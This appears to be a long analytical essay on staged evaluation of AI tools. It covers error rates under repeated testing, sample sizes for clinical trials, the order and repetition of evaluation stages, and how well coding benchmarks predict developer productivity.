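If each flawed version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is 40%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the general formula $1 - (1 - \eta)^G$, where $\eta$ is a flawed version's chance of passing and $G$ is the number of attempts.

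That calculation assumes new test data each time. Reusing the same conversations can be much worse, because the developer learns what is in the test. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a version passes every time because it makes the right decision on every stored test case, but makes the wrong one on everything else. Liang suggests keeping hidden sets of test cases and rotating them.

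An evaluator can make a similar mistake within a single attempt by adding conversations after an inconclusive result and testing again, stopping as soon as the system passes. In a simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), this kind of repeated testing raised an ordinary test's error rate from 5% to about 24% by the time the sample had grown to 200 data points. The gate should therefore fix the number of times the evaluator may look at the results, or use a test designed for repeated looks.

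New data doesn't remove the 23% risk, so the gate also needs a correction for repeated tries. If the developer is allowed five attempts, the evaluator can reduce the error rate for each attempt from 5% to 1%, which keeps the overall risk just below 5%. By the usual formula, a sound system then needs about 50% more conversations per attempt to keep a 90% chance of passing.

When the number of attempts isn't known in advance, Sun and colleagues give each attempt a smaller share of the permitted error than the last, in proportion to $1/r^2$ for attempt $r$. If the permitted error is 5% in total, the first three attempts would get about 3%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and the shares would never total more than 5%.

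Sun and colleagues tested this method on two AI data-analysis agents that another AI kept updating. Without checks, the agents' rates of false positive findings rose as high as 9.8% and 18.3%, above the 5% target. With the method, neither rate exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best acceptable updates would have given them. But the researchers could easily enlarge their samples by simulating new test data, while a clinic would need more conversations with people.

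deVadoss shows what happens if the sample can't grow. In a simulation of 24 attempts with 400 cases each, halving the permitted error every time meant that sound versions passed only 21% of the time. Repeating the same 5% test let sound versions pass 94% of the time, but at least one unacceptable version got through in 23% of the simulated sequences. A clinic that can't afford larger samples should limit the number of attempts.

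Small permitted losses can also accumulate when the developer updates a system that has already passed. Suppose a gate allows each new version to be up to 5 points less accurate than the current one. Five updates that each lose 3 points would reduce accuracy from 90% to 75%, even though each is within the margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug development, and found that it happened regularly in simulations of simple approval rules. Comparing each update with the original version as well as the current one would limit the total loss to 5 points.

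### How large must the samples be?

The sample size depends on what the gate is meant to establish. These figures use 95% confidence and, for comparisons between groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the gate must establish | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy to within 5 points | About 400 conversations |
| A fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.0% | About 2,300 patients per group |
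| A fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% | About 10,800 patients per group |
| A rate of serious harm below 3% | About 100 patients, none harmed |
| A rate of serious harm below 0.1% | About 3,000 patients, none harmed |

The first row comes from the margin of error for a percentage,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of conversations. With 400 conversations, the margin is 4.9 points if accuracy is 50% and 3.9 points if it is 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

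A system has to beat the threshold by some margin to pass. In the invented gate, where the whole interval must be above 80%, a model would have to get about 84% of 400 conversations right. deVadoss gives a stricter example, in which the evaluator must show that a system fails in less than 5% of cases. With 400 cases, the system may fail in at most 11, or 2.75%. A system with a true failure rate of 2% then passes about 89% of the time, but one with a rate of 4% passes about 12% of the time, although both rates are below 5%. If systems with a 4% failure rate are worth having, the evaluator needs a larger sample.

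Small subgroups make this harder. If a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of users, and 2% of the time for everyone else, it still passes the 400-case test 85% of the time. deVadoss calculates that an evaluator would need 31,200 randomly chosen cases to test that group properly, of which only 312 would come from the group. An evaluator who can identify the group's members may be able to recruit 312 of them directly, or at least avoid paying doctors to judge the other 30,888 cases.

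### Patients who share a clinician

For the comparison of treatment failures, the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Rates of 2.0% and 1.5% give about 10,800. Halving the difference that a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients, which is why detecting a fall to 1.0% takes far fewer.

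The formula assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others'. But patients who see the same clinical officer tend to have more similar results than patients who see different ones. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by a "design effect" of 1.5. Doing the same here raises the 10,800 patients per group to 16,200. If we also allow, as they did, for 10% of patients being unreachable afterwards, the whole trial would need about 36,000 people. Their own target was 9,000, for detecting a fall to 1.0%.

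Adding patients may not be enough. The design effect is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per officer and $\rho$ measures how similar one officer's patients are in their results. Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per officer, so a design effect of 1.5 implies that $\rho$ is about 0.0056. If each officer sees more patients, the design effect grows too. However many patients they see, 50 officers provide no more information than about $50/0.0056 \approx 8{,}900$ independent patients. That is less than 10,800, so a trial with 50 officers in each group could never reach the planned 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need more officers, and Penda's clinics had only slightly more than 100 in total.

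### When nobody has been harmed

If none of $n$ patients suffers harm, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 patients, as in AMIE's clinic study, this is about 3%. A rate of serious harm that high would be alarming, since only about 2% of patients in the Kenyan trial had a treatment failure of any kind.

In the Utah pilot, the limit depends heavily on how many cases doctors review. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford FSI, reports that doctors will retrospectively review renewals for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that they will check only 10% of those cases. If doctors review all 1,000 and find no dangerous renewals, the rate is probably below 0.3%. If they check only 100 and find none, the rate could still be 3%.

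Liang's typical safety gate allows no critical failures in the test suite, though he acknowledges that this result doesn't prove the risk is zero. The rule means little without a stated number of test cases. A system that fails critically in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing 100 cases in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing 300.

Comparing rare harms between two groups is harder still. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients died or went to hospital in the group whose officers had the tool, compared with 17 in the other group. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them.

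### Is testing too expensive?

Raman and colleagues anticipate the objection that testing assumptions costs too much to be practical. They reply that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples and that experts can reason about untestable assumptions, so the cost is "bounded and front-loaded".

This is fairly convincing for tests on conversations, even if 400 is more than a few. If a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each conversation (an invented figure), two doctors would spend about 133 hours between them on 400. Most companies that sell a medical product could afford that, though a small clinic might not. Reviewers' time does limit real studies. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,500 visits in which clinicians had used Penda's AI Consult, a number chosen partly to keep the reviewers' workload manageable.

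They also matched the sample's ages to those of all the patients, which is good for estimating an average but not for testing small groups. In the later trial, only 1.5% of patients were over 55. At that rate, 1,500 visits would include about 22 such patients, fewer than the 30 that Bellibatlu and colleagues require.

The reply is much weaker for outcome assumptions. A trial with 36,000 patients costs far more than anything before it, and it comes last. But a developer who learns early, from 400 conversations, that the model misunderstands patients can stop and avoid paying for a trial that would probably have failed. The cost is also unbounded unless the gate limits the number of attempts, because each new attempt requires new data.

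Expert reasoning costs little, but it doesn't replace a trial, as the contrast between Penda's two studies showed. Agweyu and colleagues, however, decided not to extend their trial to the 100,000 or more patients needed to detect a modest difference in rare events. For many products, nobody will ever run a trial large enough to detect a small benefit.

A trial can be smaller if it only has to rule out a serious increase in harm. Suppose a gate requires evidence that the tool doesn't raise treatment failures from 2% to 3%. If the tool makes no difference, this takes about 3,100 patients per group, or 4,600 with the Kenyan trial's allowance for clustering, which is almost exactly the size of that trial. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, which would have met this margin easily. But the researchers hadn't set a margin beforehand, and they acknowledge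 that the trial leaves uncertainty about rare harms.

Passing this gate could be enough for a cheap tool with another proven advantage, such as better records, even though it wouldn't show that the tool helps patients. A chatbot that replaces a visit to the doctor should probably have to meet a stricter margin, because an error may go unnoticed for longer.

### Does a small gap make deployment safe?

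Bad performance can be predictable too, so Raman and colleagues are wrong to claim that a small gap makes deployment safe. In the opening case, the gap for choosing the right level of care was 12 points, so the models would have passed a gate that allowed up to 15. Yet users were wrong more often than right, and they did no better than people without an LLM.

A limit on the gap can also stop a useful tool. In the *ChatBench* experiment, GPT-4o raised people's scores on high-school mathematics by 29 points, but it would have failed a gate with a 10-point limit because the gap was 15 points.

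An evaluator can narrow the gap without improving users' results. In the opening case, testing the models in full conversations with patients halves the gap for naming conditions, but users still name the right condition only 34% of the time.

Rare harms barely affect the gap. If a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 1,000 conversations, its accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. In a million conversations a month, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers.

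Differences between groups can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model does 5 points better than its benchmark score for 90% of users and 45 points worse for the other 10%. The average gap is zero, so an evaluator would miss the problem unless they looked at the groups separately.

The last stage before deployment needs its own thresholds for how well users do, how much better they do than people without the tool, and how often serious harm occurs. If a patient group is too small to test, the clinic can keep a doctor's review in place for those patients until it has enough cases.

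## In what order should the stages come, and when must they be repeated?

A system must pass a gate to enter the next stage, but evaluators disagree about the order of the stages. Raman and colleagues test task assumptions before outcome assumptions. Two other proposals come from global development, where organisations build chatbots for farmers, pupils and patients in poorer countries. One puts the trial last, while the other has evaluators run a trial earlier and repeat it when enough has changed.

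### Three orders

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) has four levels. *The London Convening*, also from the Center, describes a two-day meeting in December 2025 where thirty experts debated these levels. They agreed that each level should have minimum requirements, because many organisations and governments can't afford the most advanced methods.

| Level | Question | Minimum requirements |
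|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three criteria, including one for safety; a pass mark for each; 30 to 50 reference items; expert review of the answers |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of use; figures for how many try it and how many return; talks with users; an A/B test of improvements |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | One important change in thinking or behaviour; one early sign of harm; usage data and a short survey; a check against something outside the product |
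| 4. Impact | Does it improve health, learning or income? | A comparison group; enough people, including in subgroups; one frozen version or a few; cost data |

An A/B test gives users one of two versions of a product at random and compares the results. The reference items form a small benchmark of typical user messages paired with ideal answers. A set of 30 to 50 will expose common errors during development, but it is too small for a strict gate. Even if none of 50 answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be almost 6%.

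IDinsight, a research organisation that helped to produce the Playbook, uses the trial differently. Its *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* also begins by checking the model, the product and early changes in users' behaviour. Once the product is reasonably stable, an impact evaluation measures its benefit over having no tool. The developer then improves the product through A/B tests, using proxy outcomes where the real outcome takes too long to measure. When the context, the product or its users have changed a lot, the developer runs a new trial and repeats the cycle.

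The Playbook is also meant to be repeated, so the two proposals differ mainly in whether most of the A/B testing comes before the first trial, as in the Playbook, or after it, as in IDinsight's cycle.

Level 1 can test task assumptions if the reference items come from real users, and levels 3 and 4 test outcome assumptions. Raman and colleagues' procedure has no equivalent of level 2. None of the six questions on their BenchmarkCard is about whether people will use the tool, although clinical officers at Penda Health used the first version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits.

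### What each order saves and risks

| Order | Main saving | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task assumptions, then outcome assumptions | Faults in conversation appear before the expensive studies | Harm that depends on users' behaviour appears only at the end |
| Model, product, user, impact | Nobody pays for a trial of a product that people don't use | Many people use the product before a trial; a useful product may fail on engagement |
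| Early trial, A/B tests, new trial | Later versions start from a measured benefit | The trial may test an immature version; later gains may rest on poor proxies |

The case for testing task assumptions first is that conversations are cheap to collect. But the cheapest order also depends on how likely each test is to stop the project. Suppose a failure at either of two tests ends the project, and the results are independent. If test 1 costs $c_1$ and fails with probability $q_1$, and test 2 costs $c_2$ and fails with probability $q_2$, it is cheaper on average to start with test 1 when

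$$\frac{c_1}{q_1} < \frac{c_2}{q_2}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that conversation tests cost $20,000 and stop 30% of projects, while a trial costs $2 million and stops half. Starting with the conversation tests costs $1.42 million per project on average, compared with $2.01 million for starting with the trial, so Raman and colleagues' order makes sense here.

Testing conversations first makes less sense if the outcome test is a small behavioural study. Suppose the study costs $100,000 and stops half of projects, while the conversation tests cost $60,000 and stop only 10%. Starting with the study then costs $130,000 on average, compared with $150,000 the other way round. The study also produces conversations, as the *ChatBench* experiment did, so the evaluator may need fewer separate tests. Medicine still has a good reason to check conversations first, because the advice could hurt someone,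 but that reason is weaker when participants act out a scripted illness and nobody follows the advice.

A review of AI in cancer treatment, *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, also recommends documenting how clinicians review and override a model's recommendations, rather than waiting to do so until the model has proved accurate.

FarmerChat, a farming adviser built by Digital Green, best illustrates the risk of finding harm late. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, describes FarmerChat's progress through the Playbook. On one benchmark of crop advice, further training raised average recall, the share of correct responses the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. In a Kenyan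 survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice.

FarmerChat already serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, and the RCTs testing whether it helps them are still in progress. The survey result encouraged Digital Green to pay for those trials. But if some of the advice is bad, it does more damage when more farmers act on it, and many will have done so before a trial detects the loss. A developer can reduce this risk by expanding into randomly chosen districts first, so that the remaining districts serve as a comparison group.

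The opposite mistake is to drop a good system because of a poor proxy. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, the Playbook's forerunner by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, warns funders against asking for impact evaluations too early, because a product people don't use will probably not improve their lives. This is reasonable for a maths tutor, which pupils have to use regularly, but it is a bad rule for a chatbot that someone with chest pain stops using after it correctly sends them to hospital. Average usage can also hide the people who want the product. In the Korean dialysis trial, newer patients used the chatbots far more than experienced ones.

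A team that follows IDinsight's cycle may get disappointing trial results for a product that could have worked. To prevent this, IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* adds another stage that must be passed before the trial, a process evaluation, which checks whether everyone involved is doing what the plan requires. For example, midwives may correctly use an AI tool to identify dangerous pregnancies, but the women won't benefit if they have no transport or the hospital has no room. A trial would then find no effect, and earlier tests of the model and its users would not explain why.

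In the Kenyan trial, officers often didn't act fully on the red alerts. A strict process gate might have delayed the trial until Penda had coached its officers again. The tool would then have had a better chance of showing a benefit, but Agweyu and colleagues wanted to know how it performed under ordinary conditions. Before choosing the gate, an evaluator has to decide whether the trial should test the tool under ordinary conditions or after extra coaching.

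None of the three proposals comes with evidence that its order works better than the others. I expect the best order to depend on the cost of a trial and the harm that early users could suffer, both of which differ greatly between products.

### How far does the comparison with drug trials hold?

Raman and colleagues compare their stages to the phases of drug trials. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety in a small group, and phase 2 checks for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 compares the drug with another treatment or a placebo in a large group, and phase 4 monitors it after approval.

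*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out the equivalent stages for medical AI. It also introduces DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early live evaluation, which covers the first small studies in which a system's output affects the care of real patients.

| Purpose | Drugs | Medical AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
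| Development | Preclinical tests | Tests on a computer | A benchmark |
| Check on live cases without affecting care | No equivalent | Silent trial | The kidney ultrasound model in Toronto |
| Safety and usefulness at small scale | Phases 1 and 2 | Early live evaluation (DECIDE-AI) | AMIE in the Boston clinic |
| Safety and effectiveness at large scale | Phase 3 | Comparative study, such as an RCT | AI Consult in Kenya |
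| Monitoring after launch | Phase 4 | Continued monitoring | Checks on Utah's prescription renewals |

A DECIDE-AI study would come after the tests of task assumptions and before a large trial. The DECIDE-AI guideline lists 27 items to report, 17 of them specific to AI. The items include the system's version, its errors, how often users agreed with it and how users changed as they gained experience. Users can be patients as well as clinicians. A comparison group is optional because a study this small can rarely measure effectiveness. Vasey and colleagues stress that the guideline concerns reporting, so a study that follows it may still be badly designed.

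The experts behind DECIDE-AI disagreed about whether developers should change a system during a study. Unplanned changes can make the result of a comparative trial impossible to interpret, but changes during an early study let the developer fix problems before the trial. DECIDE-AI therefore accepts changes but requires researchers to report when and why they made each one, and whether outcomes changed afterwards. Penda's first study would have been easier to interpret if all software changes had come before it.

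The comparison with drugs fails mainly because a drug stays the same. Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical deployment environments*, point out that an algorithm has no fixed active ingredient, and that testing it on a single date or at a single hospital cannot establish that it will keep working. A developer may replace the model or rewrite its prompt, and the hospital may open new wards or change its staff. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) adds that using the AI changes the clinic, so even a fixed model would soon be working in different conditions.

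Users also change as they gain experience. The IDEAL Collaboration's *DECIDE-AI* (2022) compares medical AI to surgery, where a new operation often goes better once surgeons have practised it. A trial that begins before clinicians have learned to use a tool will underestimate its eventual benefit. Clinicians' trust in the tool also rises or falls with experience, which affects how often they follow its advice.

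Small safety studies should come before large trials for chatbots as well as drugs. But a chatbot that has passed the equivalent of a phase 3 trial may need testing again within months. Most evaluations don't reach that stage. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 187 studies of LLMs in eye care published by November 2024 and found that only four took place in real clinics.

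### How quickly does the evidence age?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

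The results of a trial that follows patients may be published after a newer model has been released, because analysis and review add months to the time needed for recruitment and follow-up. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a month after the journal accepted the Kenyan trial's paper on GPT-4o. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from one version may not apply to the next, even on similar tasks.

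The trial still shows what happened with GPT-4o, and parts of it may stay useful for much longer. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim about it. A single release can make accuracy figures and rankings out of date. Findings about people's trust, habits and working routines often last longer, though they also depend on the product. In the opening case, the 64% accuracy in conversation came from models that are now old. The finding that users often failed to submit the right answer may last longer, but a newer model that explains itself more clearly could change that too.

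*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence as decaying at different rates for different systems, with a new certification due when the strength of the evidence falls below a threshold. Nobody can observe that strength directly, and Iacono found no general rate of decay, so evaluators need signs that are easier to see that a new certification is due.

### What should trigger a repeat?

IDinsight suggests looking for changes in the context, the product and how people use it. For example, a chatbot might reach a new kind of user, a maths tutor might start teaching science, or pupils might learn to pass the tutor's tests without understanding the material. In a staged evaluation, these changes call for different responses.

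| What changed | Repeat first | When to run a new trial |
|---|---|---|
| The model or prompt | The benchmark and the conversation tests | If users' decisions or the serious errors change |
| The users or their language | The comparison with the BenchmarkCard, then conversations with the new group | If the new group may respond differently or faces greater danger |
| What the product does | Every stage, for the new function | If the new function could cause serious harm |
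| The help available without the product | The comparison with people who don't have it | If the decision to keep the product depends on its benefit |

A developer who replaces a model often updates the test cases too. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) warns that an easier test can make a model seem better than it is. Testing both models on both sets of cases separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new cases. Suppose the old model scores 80% on the old cases and 87% on the new ones, while the new model scores 79% on the old cases and 88% on the new ones. The new cases are easier, and the new model is one point worse on the old set and one point better on the new set. Comparing only the old model's 80% on the old cases with the new model's 88% on the new ones would wrongly suggest that the new model is 8 points better.

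Researchers can also run trials faster. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, ran a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Pupils with Medly scored 2.6 marks higher out of 35 than pupils who revised in their own way (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). But only 644 of the 929 pupils took the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the Medly group. Harrison and colleagues treat the result as a first signal, to be checked in further short trials with other schools and later versions.

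Short trials suit schools because a test can measure learning within weeks. Hospitals can also test alerts quickly. Harris and colleagues cite a small team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that completed ten randomised trials in a year. But administering trials faster doesn't help much when the outcome is rare or slow to appear.

During a long trial, the Playbook's requirement to freeze the product can conflict with patients' safety. If the developer discovers that the chatbot misses a dangerous symptom, it would be wrong to leave the fault in place to protect the statistics. The original trial plan can allow urgent safety fixes, provided the researchers record which version each patient used. They can then check whether the result differs between versions, though each version will have fewer patients.

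### Do the gains from successive A/B tests add up?

IDinsight suggests adding the gains from A/B tests to the benefit found in the original trial to get a rough estimate of a newer version's benefit. In symbols,

$$\tau_k = \tau_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j$$

where $\tau_0$ is the benefit of the original version over having no tool, $\delta_j$ is the gain of version $j$ over the version before it, and $\tau_k$ is the benefit of the latest version.

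Suppose 40% of people without a tool choose the right level of care, and 50% do with the original chatbot. Two updates raise this to 53% and then 55%. The estimated benefit is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 percentage points, which is the difference between 55% and 40%. The sum is exact whenever the outcome, the people and the conditions stay the same and each test measures the true effect.

Conditions may change. If people without the product start using a good free chatbot and 48% of them choose correctly, the product's benefit is only 7 points. The A/B tests can't detect this, because everyone in them has the product.

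Adding up the results of tests that run at the same time can also count the same gain twice. If a text reminder and a phone reminder each help 3% more patients, using both may not help 6% more, because many patients need only one. Testing the phone reminder on a version that already includes the text reminder avoids this by measuring only the gain the phone reminder adds.

Adding up the measured gains of only the changes that were adopted overstates the total improvement, even when conditions are stable. Suppose a developer tests ten changes that have no effect, and each test has a standard error of 1 point. If the developer adopts every change that scores higher than the current version, about five will pass by luck, and their measured gains will add up to 4 points on average. Adopting only statistically significant improvements reduces this false total to about 0.6 points. But a change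 that truly improves the score by 1 point would then pass only 17% of the time, and its measured gain when it passed would average 2.5 points.

FarmerChat's 21% rise in completed sign-ups can't be added to the 31% rise in questions that followed when a phone company waived data charges, because the two figures measure different things. Both are also proxies that don't measure harvests.

IDinsight acknowledges that the sum depends on strong assumptions, but gives no data comparing such a sum with a later trial. A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping some users on the original version and comparing it directly with the latest one. Sun and colleagues similarly compare every update with one fixed reference so that small differences don't accumulate. After five updates, a direct test with a standard error of 1 point has a margin of error of about 2 points, while the sum of five such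 tests has a margin of more than 4.

A direct comparison still doesn't show how people fare without the product. To learn that, the developer needs a group that never received it, and withholding the product becomes harder to justify once a trial has shown a benefit. A second trial is then the only good check, and it also shows whether the earlier sum was right.

### Do regulators ask for evidence in stages?

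Drug regulators require evaluation in stages, and some rules for medical AI use similar ideas. Utah's prescription pilot reduces doctors' supervision in stages, and the US Food and Drug Administration can give advance permission for software updates to a product it has authorised. Neither scheme is organised around task and outcome assumptions.

DECIDE-AI doesn't settle what a regulator should require. Vasey and colleagues left out specific regulatory processes, partly because these differ between jurisdictions, and they warn that completing the checklist doesn't replace approval.

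Critics could therefore object that staged evaluation adds work without helping a product through regulation. Raman and colleagues reply that a BenchmarkCard shows when a benchmark result is valid, which could help regulators decide who is liable if something goes wrong. They add that staged evaluation doesn't require developers to settle every assumption, just as drug regulators already accept validated proxies when the true outcome would take too long to measure.

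This reply shows that the procedure could fit with regulation, but not that regulators would reward it. Raman and colleagues name no regulator that asks for a BenchmarkCard. In practice, though, much of the work overlaps with what regulation already requires. A company that wants advance permission for updates needs representative test data and a pass mark, and steps 2 and 3 of staged evaluation can supply both. The company would still have to pay for any behavioural study or trial that the regulator didn't require.

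Buyers may ask for this evidence before regulators do. The Center for Global Development hopes that funders and governments will use the Playbook's minimum requirements when they choose AI products. A ministry that refused to buy a chatbot without level 3 evidence would give the developer a strong reason to collect that evidence.

### Will better models make the procedure unnecessary?

Raman and colleagues also consider the objection that models will eventually become good enough to make such evaluation unnecessary. They reply that high-stakes uses need proper evaluation however capable the model is. That is true, but they don't address how much the gap might shrink as models improve.

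They could shrink it considerably. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a health benchmark. A model that asks good questions can recover symptoms that patients leave out, which would reduce the losses from both task assumptions. In the Nigerian study, where many of the LLM's recommendations were unhelpful, better advice might have made a large difference.

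The advice was less of a problem in Kenya, where physicians judged most of the red alerts appropriate, so a better model could have corrected only a few of them. A newer model might have caught problems that GPT-4o missed or explained its advice more persuasively. But the only way to know whether officers would follow that advice more often is to observe them using the model.

Similarly, in the opening case, if users' accuracy stayed at 53% of the model's, a model that was always right would bring users to only 53% accuracy. A clearer model might well improve that ratio, and an evaluator could test this with a behavioural study.

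If the model makes the decision itself, decision mediation is no longer a concern, but the proxy outcome still is, because a correct answer on a benchmark may not lead to a better result for the patient. People in the comparison group also benefit from better models, which they can often use for free. A specialised medical chatbot could therefore become more accurate every year while its advantage over the alternative shrinks.

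Better models could still make some stages unnecessary. If benchmark scores correctly predicted users' results for several generations of a product, an evaluator would have good reason to trust the next score without another behavioural study. Evaluators can already rely on earlier research in this way under step 4. The developer would have to run the first few studies to find out whether the scores predict users' results, and check again if the product or its users changed.

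## Which uses of language models need all the stages?

Raman and colleagues argue that health care needs more than benchmarks, even though researchers have improved machine-learning models for decades by competing on them. Their reason is that developers can test code in a sandbox, a closed environment that reproduces the real task, but nobody can test patient care that way.

The objection is weak even without this reply, because benchmarks have mostly helped researchers compare models, and a benchmark can rank two models correctly without predicting how well people will do with either. But the reply is overstated for coding. Developers usually tell an assistant what to write, read the result and decide whether to keep it, so their decisions matter there too.

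### Is coding really a sandbox?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and the estimate of about half is adjusted for this strictness.

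Some of the rejected patches only broke a project's style rules, but others failed to fix the problem or damaged other code. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems. Even so, passing the tests was a proxy outcome for writing acceptable code, and it made the models look about twice as useful as they were. Expert reviewers revealed this gap without a trial.

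A benchmark's tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests reject correct code, and others accept incomplete code. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

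### Did benchmark gains predict the field trials?

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested code as the developer typed. The main measure was the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of work submitted for review.

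*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten the work by almost 40%.

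METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Experiment | AI tools | Measure | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 2022–2023 | Autocomplete | Pull requests per week | 26% more (6% to 46% more) |
| 16 experienced developers, early 2025 | Mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
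| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | Time per task | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | Time per task | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

Benchmark scores predicted these results poorly. In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, yet experienced developers worked more slowly with them. The rise in scores since 2022 would have been reason to expect a larger benefit than in the company experiments.

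But the experiments differ too much to show that the tools got worse. Less experienced developers gained the most in the company experiments, and Becker and colleagues chose experts working on large projects they knew well. Counting pull requests can also exaggerate a gain, because a developer with AI may split the same work into smaller pieces. Timing tasks that the developer defined beforehand avoids this.

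The figures from the second experiment probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase. An evaluator who waits until people depend on a tool may no longer be able to find a fair comparison group.

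Better models seem to increase the amount of code that people write. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, saved 180% more sets of changes. Among early users of one agent, Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after a new model came out.

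But the number of releases, the versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the app stores the researchers examined, but people's total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code. Suppose a feature takes four hours to write and six to review and release. Doubling the writing speed would save two of the ten hours, and even instant writing would save only four.

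This study was not an experiment, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were about to become busier. The researchers found very small effects when they applied the same method to two non-AI tools, which makes that explanation less likely.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. Results were more often positive when researchers asked for people's opinions than when they used objective measures. Developers' sense that they are working faster is therefore weak evidence that a tool saves time, just as the Nigerian health workers' satisfaction was weak evidence of better care.

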